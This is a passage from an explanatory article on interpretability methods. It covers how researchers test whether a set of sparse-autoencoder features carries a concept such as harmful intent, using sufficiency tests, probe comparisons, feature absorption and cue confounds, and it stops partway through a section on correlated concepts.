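# Testing whether a set of interpreted features carries a concept: sufficiency, ablation and reconstruction error

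## Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. This list is the activation, x. In Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, x has 3,584 entries. Single entries rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns thousands of such directions. Researchers inspect and name some of them, and sometimes claim that a group of them together carries a concept, such as whether a chatbot user intends harm. They commonly test such a claim by trying to read the concept from the group alone, or by removing the group and seeing what is lost.

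### Reading a concept from an activation

Here, a concept is a yes/no property of inputs, defined by a labelled dataset. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied harmful intent using harmful requests from HarmBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, both public datasets. The label describes the request rather than the model's reply, so a prompt kept the label "harmful" even when a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's refusals) had got the model to comply. The team also built harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

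The usual tool for reading a concept from an activation x is a linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and adds a constant, which gives the score w·x + c. A positive score predicts that the concept is present. Researchers find w and c from labelled examples, usually by logistic regression, which picks the values that make the correct labels most probable. For harmful intent, a cruder method sets w to the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used this method with only 100 prompts of each kind and got probes that work well on twelve small models.

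A prompt has many tokens, so researchers also have to choose which activation to probe. They can use the last token's activation or take the largest value of each activation entry across the whole prompt. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer found that these two choices, at the same layer, gave harm directions about 73° apart, but each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to activations chosen the other way. A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model represents it only along the probe's direction.

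Accuracy, the share of inputs that a probe classifies correctly, depends on the threshold and on the mix of classes. If nine prompts in ten are harmless, a probe that labels every prompt harmless is 90% accurate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because it needs no threshold and is robust to class balance. Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful intent reached an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts like those it was trained on, and 0.999 on other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

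When AUROC is close to 1, small differences can matter a good deal. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of choosing w, with mean AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the better one caught 80% of harmful prompts and the other caught 71%.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE encodes the activation and then approximately rebuilds it. The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a learned constant and replaces every negative result with zero. This produces a long list of strengths f_i, of which typically fewer than 1% are above zero on a given input. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined a Gemma-2-9b SAE whose list has 16,384 entries.

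Each strength belongs to a direction d_i, a vector with as many entries as x. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, sums them, and adds a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

This is the reconstruction. A feature is a direction d_i together with its strength f_i. The direction is fixed after training, while the strength varies from token to token. Directions usually have length 1. Without a convention like this, the strengths would mean little, because doubling d_i and halving f_i leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

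To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect the activations, and adjust the SAE to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the original design, the penalty is the sum of the strengths. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also lowers the strengths of features that should be active, so later designs control sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the k largest strengths (TopK) or learning a threshold for each feature (JumpReLU).

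This objective does not refer to harm, truth or any other concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat recovery of a given structure as a separate question from reconstruction and sparsity. A concept can be spread over several features, and a feature's boundaries can be odd. Kim and colleagues describe a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently does not fire on "state", which has its own feature. This is one reason people make claims about sets of features and not just single ones.

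The reconstruction is never perfect. Writing e for whatever it misses, e = x − x̂, gives an identity:

x = b + Σ f_i d_i + e

The decomposition holds exactly for any SAE, good or bad, because e contains whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses this decomposition and keeps the error term as a separate component of the model's computation, alongside the features.

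Now let S be the set of features that someone has interpreted as harmful intent. Write x_S for their joint contribution, the sum of f_i d_i over S, and x_R for the same sum over all the remaining features. Then

x = b + x_S + x_R + e

The constant b is the same for every input, so it can't distinguish a harmful prompt from a harmless one. That leaves three places where the concept can sit: the feature set, the remaining features and the error term. A linear probe's score breaks up in the same way:

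w·x + c = (w·b + c) + w·x_S + w·x_R + w·e

A probe on raw activations can thus succeed because of any of the last three terms, or a mixture of them, so its success alone is no evidence about S in particular. The three terms may also duplicate one another, and nothing in the training objective keeps the concept out of e.

### How a feature set gets its name

The oldest way to interpret a feature is to read texts on which it fires and look for what they share. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to represent mathematics. Looking only at the strongest activations can mislead, so Kim and colleagues sorted each feature's examples into four bands by activation strength and drew five examples from each band.

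SAEs commonly have between 16,000 and 262,000 features, too many to label by hand, so researchers give each feature's examples to another language model and ask it for a label. The procedure in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the model ten documents that activate the feature and ten that don't, and asks for a phrase that fits only the first ten. To check a label, Smith and colleagues showed a model the label and new texts, asked it to estimate how strongly the feature would activate on each text, and correlated the estimates with the actual strengths.

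Ranking starts with a concept and looks for features, the reverse of the previous two methods. For harmfulness, Smith and colleagues computed each feature's average strength on harmful prompts, subtracted its average on harmless prompts, and kept the k features with the largest differences. They got similar results when they used a sparse regression to choose the features instead.

Ranking features one at a time tends to pick near-duplicates. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) instead built sets of features step by step for image models. They started with the feature whose firing best matched the human annotations, then repeatedly added the feature that best covered the positive cases the set still missed, and stopped when the overall match no longer improved. They also found that a bigger dictionary inflates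 the match by offering more candidates, so they subtracted the score that an untrained SAE gets from the same search.

A correctly labelled feature can still be selected for the wrong concept. In an early version of their experiment, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to be a question-mark feature. Only Alpaca contained questions, since the harmful prompts were all instructions. Ranking features by class difference would have wrongly put this one in a set called "harmful intent", even though the label "question mark" was correct.

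A label can also leave out something that its feature consistently fires on. Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers each judge by hand whether the automatic labels fitted about a hundred features, then used a classifier to extend those judgements to the rest of the 16,384. By these judgements, the labels explained 45% to 51% of features well and missed a pattern in 5% to 9%. The other 43% to 46% fired on texts with no evident common thread. I would not rely on the exact shares, because most of the judgements came from the classifier. On a reference set, its judgements scored 0.23 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.60 to 0.65 for those made by hand.

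A high score from an automatic labeller is weak evidence too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had some components frozen at random values, and both scored about equally well on interpretability. *FADE* (2025) found that any single metric for evaluating a feature can be incomplete or misleading. It combines four metrics, including one that measures the feature's causal effect on the model's output.

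### Four meanings of "carries the concept"

Suppose that S has twenty features, with labels such as "weapons", "fraud" and "requests to ignore the rules", and that a researcher says they carry harmful intent. That could mean any of four things:

1. Harmful intent can be decoded from S. Given only those twenty features, a probe can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.
2. It can be decoded from nowhere else. The remaining features and the error term give a probe nothing to work with.
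3. The model reads S. When it runs normally, its later layers use what S holds to treat the prompt as harmful.
4. S changes behaviour. Turning those features up or down alters what the model does, for example whether it refuses.

Philosophers and neuroscientists have made similar distinctions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four aspects of a state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. Successful linear decoding is evidence of information in a usable format, which is roughly the first claim, and actual use is the third. The second claim, exclusivity, is not among the four aspects, and a brain area or a feature set can represent something without being the only part that does. Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation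 in large language models* (2025), also separate bearing information about a property from the system's use of that information in a task.

Other definitions combine the claims. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. The removal condition causes problems when a model holds the same information twice. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model can then use a feature without needing it, because another pathway takes over when the feature is removed. The third claim would be true of such a feature, even though removing the feature would not change the model's behaviour.

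Probes can decode harmful intent even from models edited not to refuse harmful requests. These "abliterated" models are chat models whose weights have been edited to remove the direction responsible for refusal. Llorente-Saguer found that probes decode harmful intent from their activations as well as from those of the unedited versions, to within 0.003 AUROC. The experiment used whole activations rather than SAE features, and mostly models of about a billion parameters, but it shows that a probe's success is not enough to predict what a model will do.

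The same gap appears for individual features. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9b the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and removed, one at a time, features that a statistical ranking had linked to the task. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the wider results agree with it. Across four pairs of model and SAE, a probe correctly predicted the direction of a removal's effect in only 17% to 35% of the cases where there was an effect. Predictions from the model's own gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the activation, were right in 91% to 97%. The probe did poorly partly because it used only the last token, while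 many of the features fired elsewhere, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of "no effect" as wrong.

Even a successful edit does not settle the third claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example, based on an argument by Makelov and others. An activation has three entries, and the model's output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first entry distinguishes the inputs but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is zero for both inputs, so the difference in output comes entirely from the third.

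Copying A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B changes B to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, the same as A's. The direction tracks the difference between the inputs, and editing along it changes the behaviour. But the edit transfers information from an entry the model ignores into one that is normally inactive. The third entry, which normally accounts for the difference in output, is unchanged.

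## The sufficiency test: decoding the concept from the feature set alone

The first of the four claims is that a probe can decode harmful intent from S. To test it, a researcher throws away everything in the activation except what S contributes, and checks how well a probe still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix S, using one part of the labelled data or none of it.
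2. Run the model and the SAE on the other prompts and keep only S. For each prompt this leaves either the list of strengths, f_S, or the summed vector, x_S. With twenty features in Gemma-2-9b, f_S has 20 entries and x_S has 3,584.
3. Train a probe on f_S or x_S for some of these prompts.
4. Score the probe on prompts that played no part in steps 1 or 3.
5. Train another probe on the raw activations of the same training prompts, score it on the same held-out prompts, and compare.

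Choosing S requires separate data because an SAE has so many features that some can match the labels by chance. If a dictionary had 16,384 features that each fired at random on half of all prompts, a given feature would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the labels of ten prompts exactly. About 16 features would therefore look like perfect detectors, but they would do no better than chance on new prompts.

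A score for S means little without the score for the raw activation. If S gives an AUROC of 0.90 and the raw activation gives 0.91, the concept is hard to read at this layer, and S holds nearly all the information about it that a linear probe can find there. If the raw activation gives 0.999, S is missing a lot of that information.

### Strengths or the summed vector

A probe on the strengths computes Σ v_i f_i + c, with a free weight v_i for each feature. A probe on the summed vector computes w·x_S + c. Since x_S is the sum of f_i d_i over S, that score is

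w·x_S + c = Σ (w·d_i) f_i + c

This is also a weighted sum of strengths, but the weight on each feature must equal w·d_i. If the directions in S are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, every list of weights corresponds to some w, so the two probes can compute the same weighted sums. But if d_3 = d_1 + d_2, the third weight must be the sum of the first two. Unlike a probe on f_S, a probe on x_S then couldn't give the first two features a weight of 1 and ignore the third.

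Twenty directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions will usually be linearly independent, but at most 3,584 of the 16,384 directions in a full dictionary can be. For very large sets, the strengths therefore give a linear probe more information it can use.

Near-duplicates cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose that two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.99, and that the best probe on f_S gives one feature a weight of 1 and the other −1. The weight vector w that gives the same output on x_S is ten times as long as it would be if the directions were perpendicular. Logistic regression normally penalizes long weight vectors, so the probe on x_S may miss a distinction that the probe on f_S finds easily.

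### Frozen and retrained probes

The summed vector has as many entries as the raw activation, so a probe trained on raw activations can score it without retraining. This frozen probe shows whether an existing detector would still work if it received only S. A probe retrained from scratch on x_S or f_S shows whether the information is linearly readable.

The frozen and retrained probes can give very different results. Suppose the activation encodes harmful intent twice, once in x_S and once in x_R, and the raw probe relies entirely on the copy in x_R. Its w is then perpendicular to everything in x_S, so the frozen probe gives every prompt the same score, while a retrained probe might still be perfect. Apart from sampling error, the frozen probe can't outperform the retrained one, because retraining could have selected the old w. This holds only for prompts like those in the training data.

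Dropping x_R and e can also make a frozen probe's threshold wrong. It removes their average contribution to the score, so every prompt's score may shift by a similar amount. This can preserve the ranking of prompts, and therefore the AUROC, while greatly reducing accuracy at the old threshold. Adding back the average of x_R and e corrects the shift. A retrained probe is the right choice for testing whether S holds the concept, while a frozen one suits the narrower claim that a particular detector works by reading S.

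### Can features beat the raw activation?

In step 5, a linear probe on features can beat a linear probe on raw activations, even though the features contain no information that the activations lack. The SAE computes its feature strengths from the activation, and an imperfect SAE loses some information in the process.

The premise about information is correct. By the data-processing inequality, if t is any function, t(X) has no more mutual information with a label Y than X itself has. But a linear probe can't use all the information in its input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that a limited family V of predictors can use:

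I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise (the negative log of the probability assigned to the right answer) that any predictor in V can achieve given X. The other term is the same quantity for predictors given no input. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If V is restricted, processing X can increase I_V. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. With unlimited computation, the ciphertext determines the plain text, so the two have the same mutual information with any label, but anyone trying to predict the label would much prefer the plain text.

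A linear probe on an SAE's feature strengths can detect a concept that a linear probe on the original activation misses, because the SAE's encoder replaces negative results with zero and so isn't linear. For example, an activation might have a single entry x that equals −1, 0 or 1, with the concept present when x is −1 or 1. A linear probe on x can only rank inputs by x or by −x, so its AUROC is 0.5 if −1 and 1 are equally common. An SAE could represent this activation with two features, whose directions are +1 and −1 and whose strengths are max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). The strengths add up to |x|, so a linear probe on them identifies the concept perfectly. The SAE's reconstruction equals x, so a linear probe on it still has an AUROC of 0.5. The strengths do better than the reconstruction here because the two directions are linearly dependent.

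Real models may be in a similar position. A model can encode more concepts than its activation has entries if it gives them overlapping directions and few are active at once, an arrangement called superposition. Each concept then adds to the activation linearly, but the others interfere when a linear probe reads it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, to recover a million concepts with 100 active at a time, nonlinear methods need activations with about 920 entries and linear methods need about 20,000. A typical model's activations have around 4,096. The estimates come from scaling formulas with the unknown constants set to 1, so they show only the rough size of the gap.

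Their experiments suggest that ordinary SAEs capture little of this possible gain. On the small language model Pythia-70M, the only unsupervised method to beat raw-activation probes was a form of sparse coding that computes the strengths separately for each activation instead of using a trained encoder. In synthetic tests, the directions that SAEs learned were substantially wrong, and applying the slower per-activation procedure to those directions did not close the gap. So the "never" in the argument is false, but the prediction is usually right for current SAEs.

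A wide nonlinear map can make something linearly readable without having learned anything about it, so a gain from nonlinearity also needs careful interpretation. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed the coordinates of random points in a square through 256 fixed random cosine functions, then fed the results to a small network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could read the coordinates from its output almost perfectly. Predicting the output from the coordinates distinguished this network from trained ones. The coordinates explained only about 20% of the variance in the wide random network's output, compared with 99% for a network trained to output them under a strong penalty on large weights. A random nonlinear map is thus one of several ways a feature set can pass the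 sufficiency test undeservedly.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares probes on SAE features with probes on raw activations, using a collection of 113 yes/no classification datasets. The tasks included predicting whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether one sentence logically follows from another. The main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b, with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features.

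For each dataset, the team ranked features by class difference on the training examples, much as Smith and colleagues did for harmfulness, and trained a logistic regression on the strengths of the top 16 or 128. Sixteen features make a probe that a person can inspect, while 128 perform better. On the raw activations they trained five kinds of classifier:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activation's main directions of variation (PCA)
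- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Each method got ten settings to choose from, up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, and a test set that averaged 1,945 examples.

With this many methods, the one with the best test score may have won by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data and only then looks at the test data. They ran this procedure once with the five baselines alone and once with SAE probes added, and used the difference in test AUROC to measure the benefit of adding SAE probes. With SAE probes available, the practitioner would have chosen one on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly.

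They had expected that result, since a large balanced dataset leaves little room for interpretable features to help. To make the problem harder, they cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. On eight datasets they changed the test prompts, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. For flipped labels and changed prompts, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they dropped the quiver and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of these conditions, and they often performed worse on changed prompts. The results for scarce data, imbalance and label noise also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

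The team favoured the SAE probes by using test scores to choose the SAEs and the number of features, but also helped the baselines by choosing layer 20, where the baselines did best. Including several SAE probes in the quiver makes it more likely that one will be selected because it scored well on validation data by luck, and then do worse on test data. However, the best SAE probe also scored below the best baseline when the team compared test scores directly.

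How well SAE probes compare depends heavily on the baselines. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum activation over all tokens in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random sample of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then added a comparable baseline on the raw activations, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%.

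Newer SAEs have not changed the results much on these datasets. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) applied a learned linear transformation before finding the features, but its SAEs improved only marginally on earlier ones across the 113 datasets. On SAEBench, an easier collection of 36 tasks, they also beat raw activations, but that comparison limited both to between 1 and 32 entries, and a few entries of a raw activation are a far weaker baseline than the whole activation.

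A feature set can lose to the best baseline and still pass a sufficiency test. On some of the 113 tasks, a single feature nearly suffices. One feature for living rooms reached an AUROC of 0.999 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and one for basketball reached 0.943 at identifying basketball players. But when the team translated the living-room prompts into French, that feature's AUROC fell to 0.64 because it does not fire on the French phrase. Someone who tested it only in English would have concluded that it carries the concept.

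### Rebuilding a board from features

The selection rule in those experiments doesn't depend on what the features mean. An earlier paper, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), uses the features' interpretations in the decoding. It studies two small language models, one trained only on lists of chess moves and the other only on lists of Othello moves. Linear probes can read the board position from the models' activations. The true position is always known, so it is clear what a feature should represent.

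Karvonen and colleagues defined a yes/no property for every combination of piece and square, such as "there is a knight on f3", which gave 768 properties in chess and 128 in Othello. They counted a feature as on when its strength exceeded some fraction of its maximum. For each feature, they used 1,000 games to list every property that was present at least 95% of the time when the feature was on. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any feature with that property on its list was on.

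This rule has no weights to train. Each feature can only indicate the properties it was listed for, and a feature that fires for a whole arrangement of pieces can indicate several. Karvonen and colleagues score the rebuilt board with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if the predictions are mostly right (precision) and include most of the pieces (recall), and they call this score board reconstruction. A companion measure, coverage, averages the F1 scores of the best single feature for each property.

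| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The scores for the trained models are the best from more than 500 SAEs per game, so a typical SAE does worse. Coverage in chess is only 0.48, which is the average F1 of the best single feature for each property, but the features together rebuild most of the board. Models with random weights have near-zero reconstruction scores, so having thousands of features to choose from does not by itself explain the rule's success. The remaining gap to the linear probe, 0.13 in chess and 0.04 in Othello, could come from information that the SAE lost or from information in features that fall short of 95%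 precision.

The measure has been less useful for ranking SAE designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant difference between five architectures on either score. Also, few concepts have explicit rules as chess does, so there is no complete list of properties to check features against for a concept like harmful intent.

### Why a labelled set is often incomplete

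An activation can contain a concept even when no single SAE feature represents it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the activations of a model of neutrino detector data predicted large errors in the estimated direction of a neutrino with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the study's checks for the same property. This difference is not surprising, because the probe was trained with labels and could combine all 256 entries of the activation. Sets of features can also miss information, and two properties of SAEs explain many of these gaps.

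Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested SAE features on an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters and looked for the SAE feature closest to each probe. These features did not match the probes' performance in any of the SAEs.

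One reason is feature splitting, where an SAE divides a concept among several narrower features. For example, one SAE had split "starts with L" into a feature for lowercase l and another for uppercase L. To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on the best one, two, three or more features and looked for jumps in F1. Adding a second feature raised F1 sharply for L but hardly changed it for N, so one feature was enough for N. Splitting does little harm to a labelled set, because a researcher can recognise the pieces by their labels and include them all.

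Feature absorption is harder to spot. Another SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and the linear probe classified it correctly. A different feature, which fires on "short" and its variants, fired instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main feature's cosine with the probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the concept. Removing it hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers took out the part of its direction that lay along the probe, removing the feature had no significant effect.

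The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let p and q be perpendicular unit vectors, with p the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for whatever else is distinctive about "short". If the SAE has a separate feature for each, it represents "short" with two strengths of 1, for a penalty of 2. If it instead learns the combined direction (p + q)/√2, a single strength of √2 reconstructs the same vector exactly, for a penalty of about 1.41. The "starts with S" feature then has to stay off for "short". The penalty can fall in this way whenever one concept always comes with another, as "short" always comes with an initial S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with artificial data. An SAE recovered four independent features perfectly, but when they made one feature fire only alongside another, absorption appeared only in that pair.

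They also measured how common absorption is, starting with the words that the probe got right but on which none of the letter's main features fired. Among these, they counted the words where a single other feature, aligned with the probe, clearly had the largest effect on the model's spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more often in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. The count is probably too low, because it misses cases where several other features together represent the letter or where the main feature fires only weakly.

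S can therefore fail a sufficiency test on particular inputs even though its labels cover the concept and the dictionary contains the missing information. The information about "short" is in x_R, in a feature that a person would reasonably label "the word 'short'" and leave out. To repair S, a researcher would have to find a separate feature for each exception. If harmful intent behaves the same way, a general "harmful request" feature could fail to activate on some familiar kind of request that has its own feature. An average score would show only a small loss, not that the loss falls entirely on one kind of request.

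### Choosing features by hand

A probe can select very different features from those a researcher would choose by reading labels. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, raised this in a discussion of Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent study. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with every feature understandable and nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not really a question about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to keep some and exclude others, as in his SHIFT method, which removes features judged irrelevant to a task.

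If a rule picks 16 features by class difference and a probe on them succeeds, this shows that some 16 features in the dictionary are sufficient, but it doesn't test their interpretations. In Kantamneni and colleagues' data, the best single feature for recognising headlines from the Obama years had an AUROC of 0.78. Its label was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations or identifiers", so a researcher choosing by label would not have picked it. With a keep-list, the researcher chooses features by their labels before seeing how they behave on the labelled prompts, and the probe may use only those features. Its success then depends on the labels being right. An exclude-list starts from the features that a probe prefers and removes those that look irrelevant. If the interpretation is good, the probe should then generalise better to new kinds of prompts.

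Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, with a language model in place of the human judge. For three tasks where SAE probes had performed poorly on changed prompts, they took the eight features with the largest class differences and had OpenAI's o1 rank the features' labels by relevance. Using only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the AUROC on changed prompts by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the original drop, and did not help on the third. On the living-room task, o1 ranked a feature labelled as laboratory equipment last, but that feature had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French prompts, 0.648 against 0.640 for the living-room feature. Either its label was poor or it picked up an accidental regularity in the French test set. With only three tasks and eight features each, the experiment is weak evidence about how well careful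 human selection would work.

A researcher on the harmful-intent study replied to Marks that he would have been content if the SAE probes had performed nearly as well as the raw ones. He thought a large gap meant that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a true concept for the model or because the SAE was poor. Absorption is another possible explanation, since the dictionary may hold the concept partly in features whose labels give no reason to keep them.

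## How a feature set can pass without carrying the concept

Absorption can make a feature set fail the sufficiency test even when the dictionary holds the concept. A feature set S can also pass without carrying the concept. The test measures only whether a probe can predict a dataset's labels from S, and prompts labelled harmful can differ from the rest in many ways besides harmful intent, such as topic, length or punctuation. S can also score well because it is large, or because the researcher used the test labels to choose it.

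### Cues that accompany the concept

The most detailed study of cues is *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Several groups had looked for "reasoning features" by comparing texts in which a model works through a problem step by step with ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues selected features in the same way, then tried to make them give false signals. Their reasoning texts were worked solutions to mathematics problems and step-by-step answers to general questions, and their ordinary texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They split all the texts into 64-token pieces and recorded each feature's strongest activation in each piece. For each feature, they then calculated Cohen's d, the difference between its average strongest activations in the reasoning and ordinary texts, divided by the pooled standard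 deviation. They kept the 100 features with the largest d as candidates.

For each candidate, the team found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly, inserted a few of them into ordinary text, and measured how much the activation rose. It rose significantly, by a d of at least 0.2, for 45% to 90% of candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset. That threshold is low, especially because the team counted the best result from several ways of inserting the words. With a threshold of 0.8, which by convention marks a large effect, the range is 23% to 66%.

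The other candidates did not respond to inserted words, so Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test up to 20 of them per configuration. For each feature, Gemini proposed a pattern the feature might detect and wrote ordinary text containing that pattern, to try to activate the feature. It also paraphrased reasoning texts that had activated the feature, to try to silence it. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature above half of its maximum activation on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if it lowered the feature below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

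The zero is partly due to a strict standard. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, with no limits on what it wrote, and few classifiers would pass that test. Running the same search against a probe on raw activations would show how much of the failure is specific to SAE features. The word-insertion result is easier to interpret, since a feature that fires on a coffee-machine review with "wait" added to it is not detecting reasoning. Both results are about single features, and Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many of them. But if every feature in S responds to such words, a probe on S can pass by using the words alone.

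Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the activation on a reasoning text is

x = a·v + b·g

where v is a cue direction, the same in every reasoning text, and g is the varying content of the reasoning. The content is spread randomly and evenly over m other directions, all perpendicular, and its average squared length is 1. Now suppose the dictionary is perfect, with one feature for each direction. Minimising the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute strengths shrinks every strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero.

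With a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and m = 100, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8. The content has a typical size of 1/√100 = 0.1 along each of its directions, below the cut-off of 0.2, and the theorem implies that at most 5.4% of its squared length survives. With m = 400, the bound falls below 0.01%. The features then hold the cue and almost none of the reasoning, which ends up in the error term. Real reasoning is not random noise, and a real SAE could learn a direction for any combination that recurs, so the argument explains how an SAE could keep the cue and lose the reasoning but doesn't prove that it must.

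A follow-up suggests that the activations do contain more than the usual features pick up. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied backtracking, where a text abandons one plan for another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" backtracks without the cue word "wait", which also appears in sentences that don't backtrack, such as "Please wait by the entrance". They trained one SAE on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, and two others on single-token activations, as is usual. With the cue words removed, the passage-level SAE still detected 66% of the backtracking cases, while the other two detected under 5%.

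The control for cues is to test S on examples like these two sentences, which contain either the cue or the concept but not both. An easier check is to measure how well the cues alone predict the label. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) reports features that separated high-scoring from low-scoring solutions to reasoning problems. A classifier that used only word and phrase frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. Three facts about form (the length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer) gave 0.70, though this figure varied a lot between parts of the data. Among the good solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, against 69% of the bad ones. The features were largely detecting finished answers. Testing a rule that looks for question marks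 would have revealed a similar problem with the question-mark feature in the harmful-intent data.

### When two concepts go together

The cue can also be a meaningful concept in its own right. If two yes/no labels are each balanced and have a correlation of r, they agree on a share (1 + r)/2 of examples. At a correlation of 0.8, a perfect detector of one concept is therefore 90% accurate on the other and would look like a good but imperfect detector of it.

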